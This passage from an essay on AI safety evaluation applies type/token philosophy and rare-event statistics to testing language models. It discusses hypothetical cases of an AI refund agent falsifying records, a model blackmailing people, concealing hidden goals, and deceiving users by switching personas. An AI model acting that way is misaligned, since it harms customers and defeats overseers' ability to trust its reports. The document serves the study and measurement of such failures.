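This debate is mostly about minds and AI welfare, so the following consequences for testing in the refund case are inferences.

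| Subject | The 20 test runs | The next customer's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 20 observations of one subject | The same subject |
| Physical instance | Observations of whichever machines handled the runs | Possibly a different machine |
| Virtual instance or thread | One observation each of 20 subjects | A new subject |
| Persona within a conversation | At least one subject per run | A new subject |
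| Persona across conversations | 20 observations of one character, if it appeared in every run | The same character, if it appears again |

If the subject is the conversation, every subject the tester observed has ended by the time the product is released. The tester is like a factory that tests fuses by blowing them. The factory can sell only fuses it hasn't tested, so it relies on the process that made them all, just as the tester relies on the weights and setup. Conversations have one advantage over fuses, because two with the same weights and input start in the same state. But a plan that forms halfway through one conversation belongs to that conversation alone, and the tester can't have seen the plans that will form in others.

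A company worried about one long-running agent could copy its transcript and sample many continuations with the same weights. On Chalmers's account, each continuation would inherit the original's memories, so the tester would observe several futures of the same conversation. This would come much closer to testing the deployed subject than 20 fresh runs would.

If the subject is a persona that recurs, the runs are repeated observations of one character, as when an employer watches the same employee handle 20 disputes. This holds only if the persona is stable. A 5% falsification rate could mean that the Assistant occasionally falsifies records, or that the Assistant never does and a different persona falsifies them in one run out of 20.

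Longer runs could help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose each conversation covers ten disputes. If one stable persona falsifies each record with an independent probability of 5%, about 40% of conversations will contain at least one false record (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). If instead a second persona takes over 5% of conversations from the start and falsifies everything, 5% of conversations will contain ten false records each and the rest will contain none. Both cases average 0.5 false records per conversation. Clustering wouldn't prove that the persona had changed, because one false record might lead the same persona to add others later in the conversation for consistency. The tester could then check whether the activations in those runs had moved along a persona vector before the first false record appeared.

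Short tests could also miss a persona that appears only after a long conversation. The drift towards Aura took many turns of a particular kind, so a thousand one-question tests of the Assistant would provide little evidence about Aura.

### Whether safety needs more than behaviour

A practical tester may object that the identity of the subject doesn't matter, because false records harm customers whatever wrote them. The objection is correct for rates of harmful output. The probability of a harmful run is a sum over possible runs, and it has the same value whether those runs belong to one model, 20 conversations or two personas. The tester should therefore choose disputes, count failures and calculate error bars the same way in every case.

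Claims about hidden goals are different because people use them to predict behaviour in untested situations. Suppose a tester asks a model in 1,000 conversations whether it is concealing a goal, and the model always says no. If goals belong to the Assistant, and the Assistant is honest and stable, the denials are good evidence about later conversations. If goals form within conversations, the denials are direct evidence about those 1,000 conversations and only indirect evidence about others. If the model has goals of its own behind the Assistant, the tester has questioned the wrong subject, and even an honest Assistant might not know the answer.

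Deception raises a similar problem. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so no persona lies in the second case, but the user is misled just as badly. A test for internal signs of lying might catch Alice and miss the switch. A test that only counted false denials would catch both, which favours the practical tester, but only if it included a question about the Olympics.

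The choice of subject also affects responsibility, since we hold people responsible only for their own actions. If the refund agent that falsified a record was a single conversation, it no longer exists, and the agents now serving other customers did nothing wrong. If it was a persona, that same agent may be serving all of them. The company has equally good reason to suspend the service in both cases, because the risk of another false record is the same.

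## When a property of tokens belongs to their type

A company that suspends its refund agent over one false record is treating what happened in one run as a reason to worry about the others. Philosophers have studied this step from a token to its type using words, songs and flags as examples. Only some properties of tokens also belong to their type, and a type can have properties that none of its tokens has.

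### How a type gets its properties

The philosopher Richard Wollheim used the example of the Red Flag, the emblem of the workers' movement. Every red flag is rectangular and so, he thought, is the Red Flag itself. Linda Wetzel's encyclopedia entry on types and tokens, later replaced by Liebesman's, explains his reasoning. A type shares a property with its tokens when they have that property because they are tokens of that type. Red flags are rectangular because that is the shape of the Red Flag. If the wind tears one of them, the tear has nothing to do with what the Red Flag is, so it belongs only to that flag.

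"The", by contrast, is the most common word in English because it has more tokens than any other word. Pain is common after surgery in the same way, although no single episode is common.

A type can also have a property regardless of what its tokens are like. Liebesman imagines writing a song and stipulating that it lasts three minutes. Its only two performances are by incompetent musicians who get the length wrong, but the song is still three minutes long. Similarly, if someone coins the word "notokes" by describing it, and the world ends before anyone uses it, the word still starts with "n".

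### Properly formed tokens

If a song is an abstract thing that never plays, it is puzzling how it can last three minutes. Dodd and Letts (2017), in *Types, Tokens, and Talk about Musical Works*, discuss the same puzzle with Verdi's *Aida*, which ends very softly. A sound's loudness depends on how strongly air molecules vibrate, but if an opera is a type, it has no molecules.

They defend an answer from the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, who classed musical works as norm kinds, meaning kinds that can have both properly and improperly formed examples. On this account, "*Aida* ends softly" means that a performance of *Aida* must end softly to be properly formed. The sentence stays true even if a conductor insists on a loud ending, and it would be true even if nobody had ever performed the opera.

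Critics object that, on this account, "ends softly" means one thing for operas and another for performances. A word with two meanings usually sounds odd when used once for both, yet it sounds natural to say that *Aida* ends softly and so did last night's performance. Dodd and Letts accept this as some evidence against the account, but they think ordinary speakers could easily miss such a subtle ambiguity. If they are right, people can move from a claim about what tokens should be like to a claim about what a token was like without noticing.

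### How tokens can be evidence about a type

People see and hear tokens, yet they know things about types. The philosopher Zoltán Szabó asked what relation between the two makes this possible. The relation has to explain why information about tokens can help justify a belief about their type.

Szabó considered two answers. On the instantiation view, a type is a natural kind and its tokens are samples of it, so we learn about the type by ordinary induction, as a chemist learns about mercury from samples. On the representation view, which Szabó preferred for words, a token stands for its type as a map stands for a country. A map of Canada shows Alberta to the left of Ontario, and from this we learn that Alberta is west of Ontario without observing either province.

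Liebesman doubts that the representation view works for much besides words. A performance of a symphony doesn't obviously represent the symphony, and it would be even stranger to say that a headache represents a type of pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Types and Tokens*, Szabó noticed this difficulty himself. Liebesman suggests that we may learn about different types in different ways.

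Sylvain Bromberger had earlier worked out a version of the inductive answer for linguistics. He distinguished projectible questions about a token from individuating ones. "What is its freezing point?" is projectible, because the answer for one sample of a substance holds for the others. "Where was it on June 13th, 2005?" is individuating, because the answer picks out one sample and has no bearing on the rest. For Bromberger, a type is a model of all its tokens that has the same answers as they do to projectible questions and no answers to individuating ones. He called the principle that lets linguists reason from tokens to types the Platonic Relationship Principle.

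Wetzel replies that the tokens of a word share too little for this to work. "Colour" has two current spellings and eighteen older ones, and British speakers pronounce "extraordinary" with two to six syllables. She thinks that the tokens of a word often have nothing in common except being tokens of that word. The type still has properties based on some of its tokens, but in a more complicated way than Bromberger's principle allows.

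### Three claims about refusing

"The model refuses harmful requests", "the model refuses in 97% of runs" and "the model is designed to refuse" describe different properties, even though they sound like stronger and weaker versions of one claim. Evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

A single run can refuse, so "the model refuses" attributes to the type a property that its tokens can also have, like the flag's rectangular shape. Under Wollheim's condition, the property belongs to the model only if its runs refuse because they are runs of that model. That condition isn't met if a separate filter blocks the requests. A tester could check by switching the filter off, or by sending the same requests to a copy of the weights saved before safety training. If the earlier copy complies and the later one refuses, the refusals come from something in the later weights.

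The 97% refusal rate resembles the commonness of "the" in that no single run refuses 97% of the time. But the figure could mean either the share of completed runs that refused or the probability of refusal that the weights and setup fix before any run. The share depends entirely on those runs, as a word's commonness depends on its tokens. The probability is more like the first letter of "notokes", which the word has even if nobody writes it, because the model would have that probability even if nobody ever ran it. The two numbers usually differ. If each run independently has a 97% chance of refusing, exactly 97 out of 100 runs will refuse only about 23% of the time.

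Being designed to refuse resembles the song's length. The developer's specification and training records can establish that a model was designed to refuse, and no number of harmful runs can refute it, so a company could truthfully say this of a model that complies with half of all harmful requests. But Liebesman's stipulation is enough to make his song three minutes long, whereas writing "the model refuses" in a specification doesn't by itself change any weights.

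| Claim | Comparable claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | The Red Flag is rectangular | Refusals that come from the weights, over varied requests |
| The model refused in 97% of its runs | "The" is the commonest word | A count of the runs |
| The model has a 97% chance of refusing | "Notokes" starts with "n" | Independent runs from a stated setup |
| The model is designed to refuse | The song lasts three minutes | The specification and training records |

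### Whether results describe only the sampled runs

A sceptic might say that the refund test's results describe only the 20 runs, and that "the model" is just a convenient name for those runs. Liebesman considers a similar proposal about words, that "the" refers to all its printed and spoken tokens taken together. This explains quite well how "the" can be common, because the tokens are common as a group even though none is common alone.

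The proposal has trouble with other cases. "Notokes" has no tokens to refer to, and the two performances of the three-minute song are both the wrong length. Liebesman's third objection is that musicians have performed the song twice and could have performed it many more times, but those two performances could not have been a group of three. Wetzel makes a similar point about sets. If George W. Bush had never been born, the set of all human beings would have been a different set, but humanity would still have been the same species.

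The tester in the refund case could have run the model a 21st time, but the result would have been a different collection of runs. A statement about what the model would do next therefore can't be a statement about the collection of 20. Error bars support the same conclusion. Of the 20 runs, 5% were scored as containing a false record, and as a description of those runs, that figure has no sampling error. Anyone who reports a standard error of 4.9 points with it is therefore making a claim about something other than those runs.

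Liebesman doesn't consider any of these objections decisive, and the sceptic could reply that the relevant collection is all the runs the model could produce. For music, the equivalent collection would include performances that never take place, and Dodd and Letts point out that it is controversial whether such performances exist. Possible runs of a model are less mysterious, because the weights and sampling settings give each one a definite probability. But a sceptic who makes this reply has given up the original position, because results that describe runs that never happened describe more than the sample. The sceptic's view is now very close to the probability view.

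A more careful sceptic would accept that the model is distinct from its runs but deny that 20 runs justify any belief about it. This raises Szabó's question again, and neither of his answers fits perfectly. A transcript doesn't represent a model the way a map represents Canada. Induction from samples fits better, but Bromberger's principle requires the tokens to agree, and here 19 runs left the record unchanged while one falsified it.

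All 20 runs used the same weights, setup and starting input. Before the first text token, each therefore had the same probability of ending in a false record, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. By Bromberger's test, that probability belongs to the type, but the falsification itself doesn't.

The tester can estimate that probability from the 20 runs because the same weights and settings produced each run with fresh random numbers. No random process determines when people say "the", so Szabó's question is easier to answer for models than for words, as long as the setup stays the same.

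### Why harmful runs can't be set aside as malformed

A developer who has read Wolterstorff might argue that the refund agent is honest and the false record was a malfunction. Being honest would then be like ending softly. Only honest runs would count as properly formed runs of the agent, so one dishonest run wouldn't show that the agent is dishonest.

Any agent could pass a test that discards dishonest runs as malformed. If the tester removes the one dishonest run, all 19 remaining runs are honest. If the agent had falsified 19 records, it would still have a perfect score on the one remaining run. If it had falsified all 20, "every properly formed run is honest" would be true only because no properly formed runs would be left. Dodd and Letts use this point against a rival account of *Aida*, on which "*Aida* ends softly" means that every properly formed performance ends softly. On that account,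 if there were no properly formed performances, it would also be true that *Aida* ends loudly.

Norm kinds make sense for music because the composer sets the standard and other people play the wrong notes. We blame a bad performance of Verdi on the musicians, not the score. In the refund case, the same weights and sampling procedure produced both the good runs and the bad one, so there is no separate performer to blame. The closest equivalent to a score is the developer's specification, which would make the model the performer. On that comparison, a harmful run is a bad performance by the model, which is what a safety evaluation is meant to detect.

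A token can also go very wrong and still belong to its type. The philosopher David Kaplan imagined someone who repeats each word she hears while filters radically distort her speech. He argued that she is still saying the word, however different it sounds. Likewise, the run with the false record is still a run of the model.

Testers sometimes have good reason to exclude a run. Suppose the connection to the order database failed at the start of three of the 20 runs, and none of those three produced a false record. Those runs are weak evidence of what the agent does with a working database, and without them the result is one false record in 17 runs, or 5.9%. Excluding them is legitimate because the tester can check the connection without knowing whether a run was harmful, and can apply the same check to all 20. The exclusion would be harder to justify if the connection tended to fail when the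 agent attempted an unusual edit, because it would remove harmful runs more often than harmless ones. The safest course is to write the exclusion rule before reading any transcripts.

Whether it is fair to exclude some outputs also depends on the claim being tested. Harding and Sharadin discard refusals when they test whether a model can do a task, because a refusal isn't an attempt. A tester who wants to know how often the model complies with harmful requests has to count those refusals.

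### What "the model blackmails" asserts

People say "the model blackmails" or "the model refuses" without stating how often, and rarely describe models in terms of types or properly formed runs. Linguists call general statements like these about a kind generics. Another example is "tigers are striped". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, a generic doesn't specify how many members of the kind have the property. For example, "ravens are black" doesn't answer the question of how many ravens are black, whereas "most ravens are black" does.

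The number of cases needed to make a generic acceptable varies enormously.

| Generic | Share with the property | Do people accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus | Under 1% | Yes |
| Ticks carry Lyme disease | About 1% | Yes |
| Books are paperbacks | Over 80% | No |
| Humans are right-handed | Over 90% | No |

A generic can be true even if it describes something abnormal for the kind. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true although, as the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie (2007) points out, it is abnormal for a mosquito to carry the virus. If generics described what is normal for a kind, "mosquitoes don't carry West Nile virus" would have the better claim to be true. Normality can still explain why "dogs have four legs" is true although some dogs have lost a leg.

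Another theory, by the linguist Ariel Cohen, allows a generic to be true by comparison. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true, roughly, if a random mosquito is more likely to carry it than a random insect. Leslie objects that fleas might also start to carry the virus, at a higher rate, and then multiply until they outnumbered all other insects. A random mosquito would then no longer be more likely than a random insect to carry the virus, so the sentence would become false on Cohen's theory, though people could still catch the virus from a mosquito. A comparative reading of "the model blackmails" would have the same defect, because the sentence could become false when other developers released worse models, even if the model itself stayed the same.

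Suppose a model blackmails someone in 1% of runs of a test scenario and declines to in the other 99%. "The model blackmails" seems acceptable, like the sentence about mosquitoes, because the behaviour is dangerous and the model sometimes does it. "The model refuses to blackmail" also seems acceptable, like "dogs have four legs". If two newspapers printed these sentences as headlines about the same 1,000 runs, most readers would think one of them was wrong.

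The meaning of such sentences also depends on context. The philosopher Rachel Sterken gives the example of "cats are black". If parents say it to teach a child what cats are like, it seems to require that all cats be black. If a pupil says it when a teacher asks what colours cats come in, a few black cats are enough. Similarly, "the model blackmails" could answer "what might this model do?" or "what is this model like?", and a fair answer to the first question might be a badly misleading answer to the second. Sterken also argues that people are mistaken to accept sentences like the one about mosquitoes. The meaning of a safety report shouldn't depend on whether she is right.

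Strictly speaking, a sentence about one particular model resembles "Mary smokes after work", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a habitual. Many linguists analyse such sentences with an unspoken operator, Gen, that relates a range of events to what happens in them:

Gen e [e is a relevant event involving Mary, and e occurs after work] [Mary smokes in e]

For a model, the equivalent would be:

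Gen e [e is a relevant event in which the model receives a harmful request] [the model refuses in e]

Gen doesn't specify how often the model refuses, and "relevant" doesn't specify which requests, prompts or tools count. A report can fill both gaps by giving a rate and describing the setup, as in "The model refused 970 of 1,000 requests from this list, at temperature 1, with this system prompt and this judge." Another tester can check whether this is true. If the model is later shown to comply under a different prompt, nobody has to argue about whether the original statement allowed for exceptions.

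Experiments also suggest that generics distort people's estimates of probability. Only female ducks lay eggs, so a duck can't be more likely to lay eggs than to be female. Yet Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg found that people were more likely to judge that an arbitrary duck lays eggs than that it is female. Participants presumably accepted "ducks lay eggs", rejected "ducks are female", and applied both judgments to individual ducks. The experiment didn't involve AI systems, but a reader who has accepted "the model blackmails" might well overestimate the chance of blackmail in a particular run for the same reason.

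People use some generic statements to express rules. "Boys don't cry" usually means that they shouldn't, and the speaker doesn't withdraw it because many boys do. When a company announces that its assistant "doesn't give medical advice", it may likewise be stating its policy, while customers take it as a report of what the assistant does. The company could avoid the confusion by publishing the policy and the measured rate of violations separately.

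Generics still have legitimate uses. Lemeire, in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, notes that scientists often use unquantified generalisations, such as "sound waves carry gravitational mass". A precise rate from one scenario can also leave out something important, such as that the model blackmailed people in nine of twelve scenarios, but the tester can report that count and the rate in each scenario without writing "the model blackmails".

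### Which type the runs belong to

The literature on types helps sort these claims but does little to settle the dispute between the four views. It gives good reasons not to call the runs that someone happened to collect "the model", but all four views can accept that. It doesn't determine how far a result extends beyond the setup that produced it.

One reason is that a run isn't obviously a token of a model. Tosses of a coin aren't tokens of the coin. Copies of the weights on different servers seem to be better candidates for tokens of the model. The 20 runs are more clearly tokens of a type of event, such as "a run of these weights on this dispute with this prompt". They are also tokens of broader types, such as "a run of this refund agent" and "a run of these weights".

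Dodd and Letts discuss a musical case with the same structure. Every performance of Beethoven's *Grosse Fuge* is also a token of the fugue as a musical form, because anything that meets the conditions for being the *Grosse Fuge* meets the conditions for being a fugue. Whatever is true of all properly formed fugues must therefore be true of the *Grosse Fuge*. But what is true of the *Grosse Fuge* need not be true of all fugues, since it is for string quartet and many fugues are for organ.

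The 5% is an estimate for the narrowest of the three types of run. On the setup view, it supports no conclusion about the broader types until someone produces evidence about other setups. On the disposition view, at least some of what the tester learned should hold for those types too. On the persona view, the runs may instead be tokens of how one character behaves, and that character might also appear in runs unrelated to refunds. The 20 transcripts are compatible with all three views.

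## What a sample without failures says about rare behaviour

Developers often have to interpret a test that found no failures. Suppose the company rewrites the refund agent's prompt, and the tester runs the agent once on each of 300 disputes drawn at random from the company's records. None of the runs contains a false record. The estimated harm rate is then 0%, and Miller's formula gives a standard error of 0. That standard error can't be right, since an agent that falsified a record in one of every 1,000 runs would still produce 300 clean runs about 74% of the time.

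### The zero-failure bound

If each run has a probability p of containing a false record, and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would give a clean sample less than a 5% chance. The largest p that survives is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

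| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the harm rate | Harmful runs this allows in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

After 300 clean runs, the company can't rule out about 10,000 false records in its next million disputes. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to the 0.99% limit, so the company shouldn't necessarily expect that many. The probability that the rate is below 0.99% also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the runs, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

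The bound assumes that the runs are independent, so it has to be corrected for a benchmark of reworded prompts. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within groups. If the 300 prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 88 independent prompts, and the limit would rise to roughly 3.3%. This is approximate because the correction strictly applies to variances. The limit would also rise if the judge missed some false records. If it missed a fifth of them, the limit for the original 300 disputes would go from 0.99% to 1.24%.

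### How much a clean sample should change the odds

Kaur's preprint on red-teaming asks how far a clean sample should shift someone's belief between two particular harm rates. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the contribution is to apply it to the design of evaluations. One hypothesis is that the harm rate is p, and the other is that it is a fraction r of p. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, for a model that is half as harmful. A clean sample of n runs multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

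Λ = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]^n

To bring this factor down to a chosen value τ, the tester needs

n = ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ ÷ [p(1 − r)]

Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. After 138 prompts with no harmful response, the odds that the rate is 1% fall by half, and after 458 they fall to a tenth. AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for both. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, halving the odds of the higher rate takes 13,862 prompts.

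The choice of τ should depend on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The regulator should want the odds of the higher rate to fall to one in 100, which takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at one in 10,000.

Kaur's two main theorems solve the formula for the harm rate. For the largest feasible number of trials, they give the rate above which a clean sample can move the odds by the required factor and below which it can't. For 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and a halving of the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. A million trials would lower it to 1.4 in a million, and comparing p with a rate of zero instead of half of p would halve it. The boundary therefore depends heavily on these choices, although Kaur calls the second theorem an impossibility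 result. That theorem also applies only to clean samples of independent trials, so it doesn't rule out other evidence about rarer harms.

Kaur also compares a sample with no harmful outputs to a sample with one. The table shows how much each sample multiplies the odds of the higher rate, for 520 prompts and r = 0.5.

| Higher harm rate | No harmful outputs | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
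| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

When a harm is rare, a sample without failures changes the odds very little, while a single failure nearly doubles them. The two are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about ln(1/r) ÷ [2n(1 − r)], which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. Above that rate, the sample without failures is stronger evidence, and Kaur points out that at 1% it is 1.4 times as strong as a single failure.

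In that comparison, both results favour the *safer* hypothesis at 1%. A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and a model with a 0.5% rate should produce two or three, so a single harmful output is fewer than expected at either rate. It would therefore be a misreading to conclude that a clean benchmark can cancel out an alarming failure. The calculation concerns only how often the harm occurs, not whether the model can produce it at all.

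Better attacks can provide more evidence than longer lists of prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same at a harm rate of one in 1,000. Kaur made up the 90% and 10% as an illustration, and real figures are hard to get. To estimate the 90%, a laboratory would have to try the campaign on a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur writes that almost no laboratories report such a figure. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has also run only one trial.

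### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

The zero-failure bound counts all clean runs equally, even though a clean run on a dispute where the agent had a 2% chance of falsifying the record is more worrying than one where the chance was one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences in probability to forecast failures that no test run has shown.

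"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" measures each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled output shows the behaviour. It defines Q(n) as the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. In a deployment with n queries, the highest elicitation probability should be somewhere near Q(n). A test with 1,000 queries gives estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) requires extrapolation.

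For this, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as the worst flood in a century, shows that the highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

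log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The logarithm of S is a straight-line function of the score, with slope a and intercept b fitted by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast score, −(log n + b)/a, which is then converted back into a probability.

Suppose that one dispute in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false record, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Let p be the chance for the most dangerous dispute. On a line through these two points, every tenfold increase in the number of disputes divides −log p by 1.5. The forecast for p is then 0.2% among 10,000 disputes, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. A tester who ran each of the original 1,000 disputes once would almost certainly have seen no false record.

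The same curve gives a forecast of the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output when each query runs once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful output over many queries can be high even if no query is dangerous by itself. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, and the runs fail independently, the chance of at least one is 63%.

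To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the probability that a Claude model would give one fixed harmful answer, because they could calculate this from token probabilities without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

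The Gumbel method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. That average implies that the 28% of forecasts outside a factor of ten missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These were mostly errors about very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was under 0.02. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time with the Gumbel method and 72% with the simpler one.

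A model can give the same harmful instructions in many ways, so a fixed answer is a poor stand-in for harm. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 queries, sampling at least 100 outputs for each and checking them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities in this experiment were much higher, since 100 samples are too few to measure a probability of one in a million.

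In all these experiments, the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the test, and their queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries because the line would need to go only a little further on a logarithmic scale. But a trend that fits a straight line well over three orders of magnitude could curve over the next three.

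### When the forecast is too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines two conditions for an accurate forecast. The tail has to stay straight up to deployment scale, and the test has to include the kinds of input that will prove most dangerous. If the refund agent falsifies records mainly when a customer threatens to sue, and such threats occur in one dispute in 100,000, a test of 1,000 disputes will probably contain none. The ten highest scores will then come from ordinary disputes, and extending their line will forecast the agent's behaviour only in ordinary disputes.

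Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can push it either way, and a kind of input missing from the test pushes it down. Jones and colleagues found that forecasts tend to be too high, but this tendency is not a safety margin, because it could disappear when the test misses a dangerous kind of input.

Schwarzer and Niekum found such a case using prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real user conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they forecast from 250 prompts to a deployment of 2,050 others and came out 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. The deployment was only about eight times as large as the test, so even a short extrapolation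 can be far off.

They address this by training the model to make its behaviour easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast results in the deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the average squared error on new inputs by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. The method presumably helps only with dangers that appear in the training inputs, so a developer would still need to test the forecasts on inputs from elsewhere.

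Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address a different weakness, which is that one fixed answer is used to represent all harmful ones. They use a sampling method, described below, to estimate the probability that a model gives any answer a judge would call harmful. They had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, estimated this probability for every version, and used the results from 30% of the versions to predict the worst cases in the other 70%.

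The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. The random split put rewordings of the same requests on both sides, so most of the "unseen" requests were new only in their wording. The simulated deployment was also little more than twice the size of the evaluation set.

### Making rare behaviour common enough to count

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs takes 100,000 runs on average to produce a single example, and a tester needs dozens of examples for a precise estimate. Importance sampling gets round this by drawing from a biased version of the model that shows the behaviour more often, then correcting for the bias. If p(y) is the probability of run y under the original model and q(y) its probability under the biased one, the estimate from n biased runs is

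estimated rate = (1/n) × the sum, over the harmful runs, of p(y)/q(y)

Suppose the refund agent falsifies a record in one run out of 10,000, and an altered version does so in one run out of five. If every harmful run is 2,000 times as likely under the altered version, the tester counts each one as 1/2,000 of a run. In 1,000 runs of the altered version, the tester would expect 200 harmful runs, which gives an estimate of 200 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 6% of that estimate. In 1,000 runs of the original agent, the tester would have a 90% chance of seeing no false record.

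In practice the ratio differs from run to run, and the biased version may miss some forms of the behaviour. If the original agent sometimes falsifies records by editing them and sometimes by deleting them, but the biased version almost always edits, the estimate will probably leave out the deletions. The tester would see many harmful runs and no obvious sign that the deletions were missing.

Angell and colleagues make their biased versions by steering, which works like adding a persona vector. In their tests on small open models, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They left out requests for which no ordinary sample was harmful, so this comparison can't test their smallest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion.

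Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) provide a harder test in *PosteriorBench*. They sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in total, from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. They searched the responses for seven easily detected behaviours, such as swearing, using a Chinese character or mentioning goblins. From these they built 21 tasks with known rates between about one in 100,000 and one in ten.

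For each task, a method had to build a biased sampler that showed the behaviour at least 10% of the time. Xun and colleagues compared the sampler's examples with genuine ones in two ways. The forward KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over genuine examples, where p and q are now the probabilities among runs that show the behaviour. It is high if the sampler misses forms that the behaviour takes in the original model. The reverse divergence is the average of log(q/p) over the sampler's examples. It is high if the original model would hardly ever produce them.

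No method gave faithful results with little compute. A system prompt that encouraged the behaviour needed little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences, where an inference is roughly one pass of the model over a response. Fine-tuning on genuine examples eventually did better, but it caught up only after about a million inferences, because someone had to find the examples first. Several more elaborate training methods were no better than simple fine-tuning.

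The best prompt-based methods produced rate estimates that were off by a factor of about 20 to 90 on average, and fine-tuning at its largest budget was off by a factor of about four. At that budget, fine-tuning had used around three million ordinary samples, which would have contained about 30 examples of the behaviour even on the rarest task. Counting those examples would have given the rate to within about 20%, so anyone who wanted only the rate would have got a better estimate by counting than by using the biased sampler.

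A sampler needs roughly e^D ÷ h draws for an accurate estimate, where D is its forward divergence and h is the share of its runs that show the behaviour. A sampler with a divergence of 10 and a share of 25% needs about 88,000 draws. Xun and colleagues used 960. Samplers that needed fewer than 960 draws had a median error of about 7%. Most of the others underestimated the behaviour's rate, and the size of the underestimate grew with the number of draws needed.

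The choice of behaviours helps explain why these results differ from those of Angell and colleagues. In *PosteriorBench*, steering reached the 10% threshold on 12 of the 21 tasks and failed every time on the other nine. On a larger set of prompts, it always worked for swearing but failed every time for goblins. Angell and colleagues applied it to harmful answers, sycophancy and hallucination, for which researchers already had good steering vectors. A tester should therefore check the method on each new behaviour, in a case where the behaviour is common enough to confirm the result by ordinary sampling. Xun and colleagues also found that every method did worse on longer responses that needed a judge, which is closer to the refund agent's situation.

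Importance sampling also requires access to the probabilities of whole runs, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's responses. It starts with a random sample of prompts and keeps those with the most severe responses. It then makes small random changes to them to find more prompts with responses at least as severe, and repeats the process. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, and a fifth of the final prompts reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. The paper uses this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, in some cases with only 200 evaluations.

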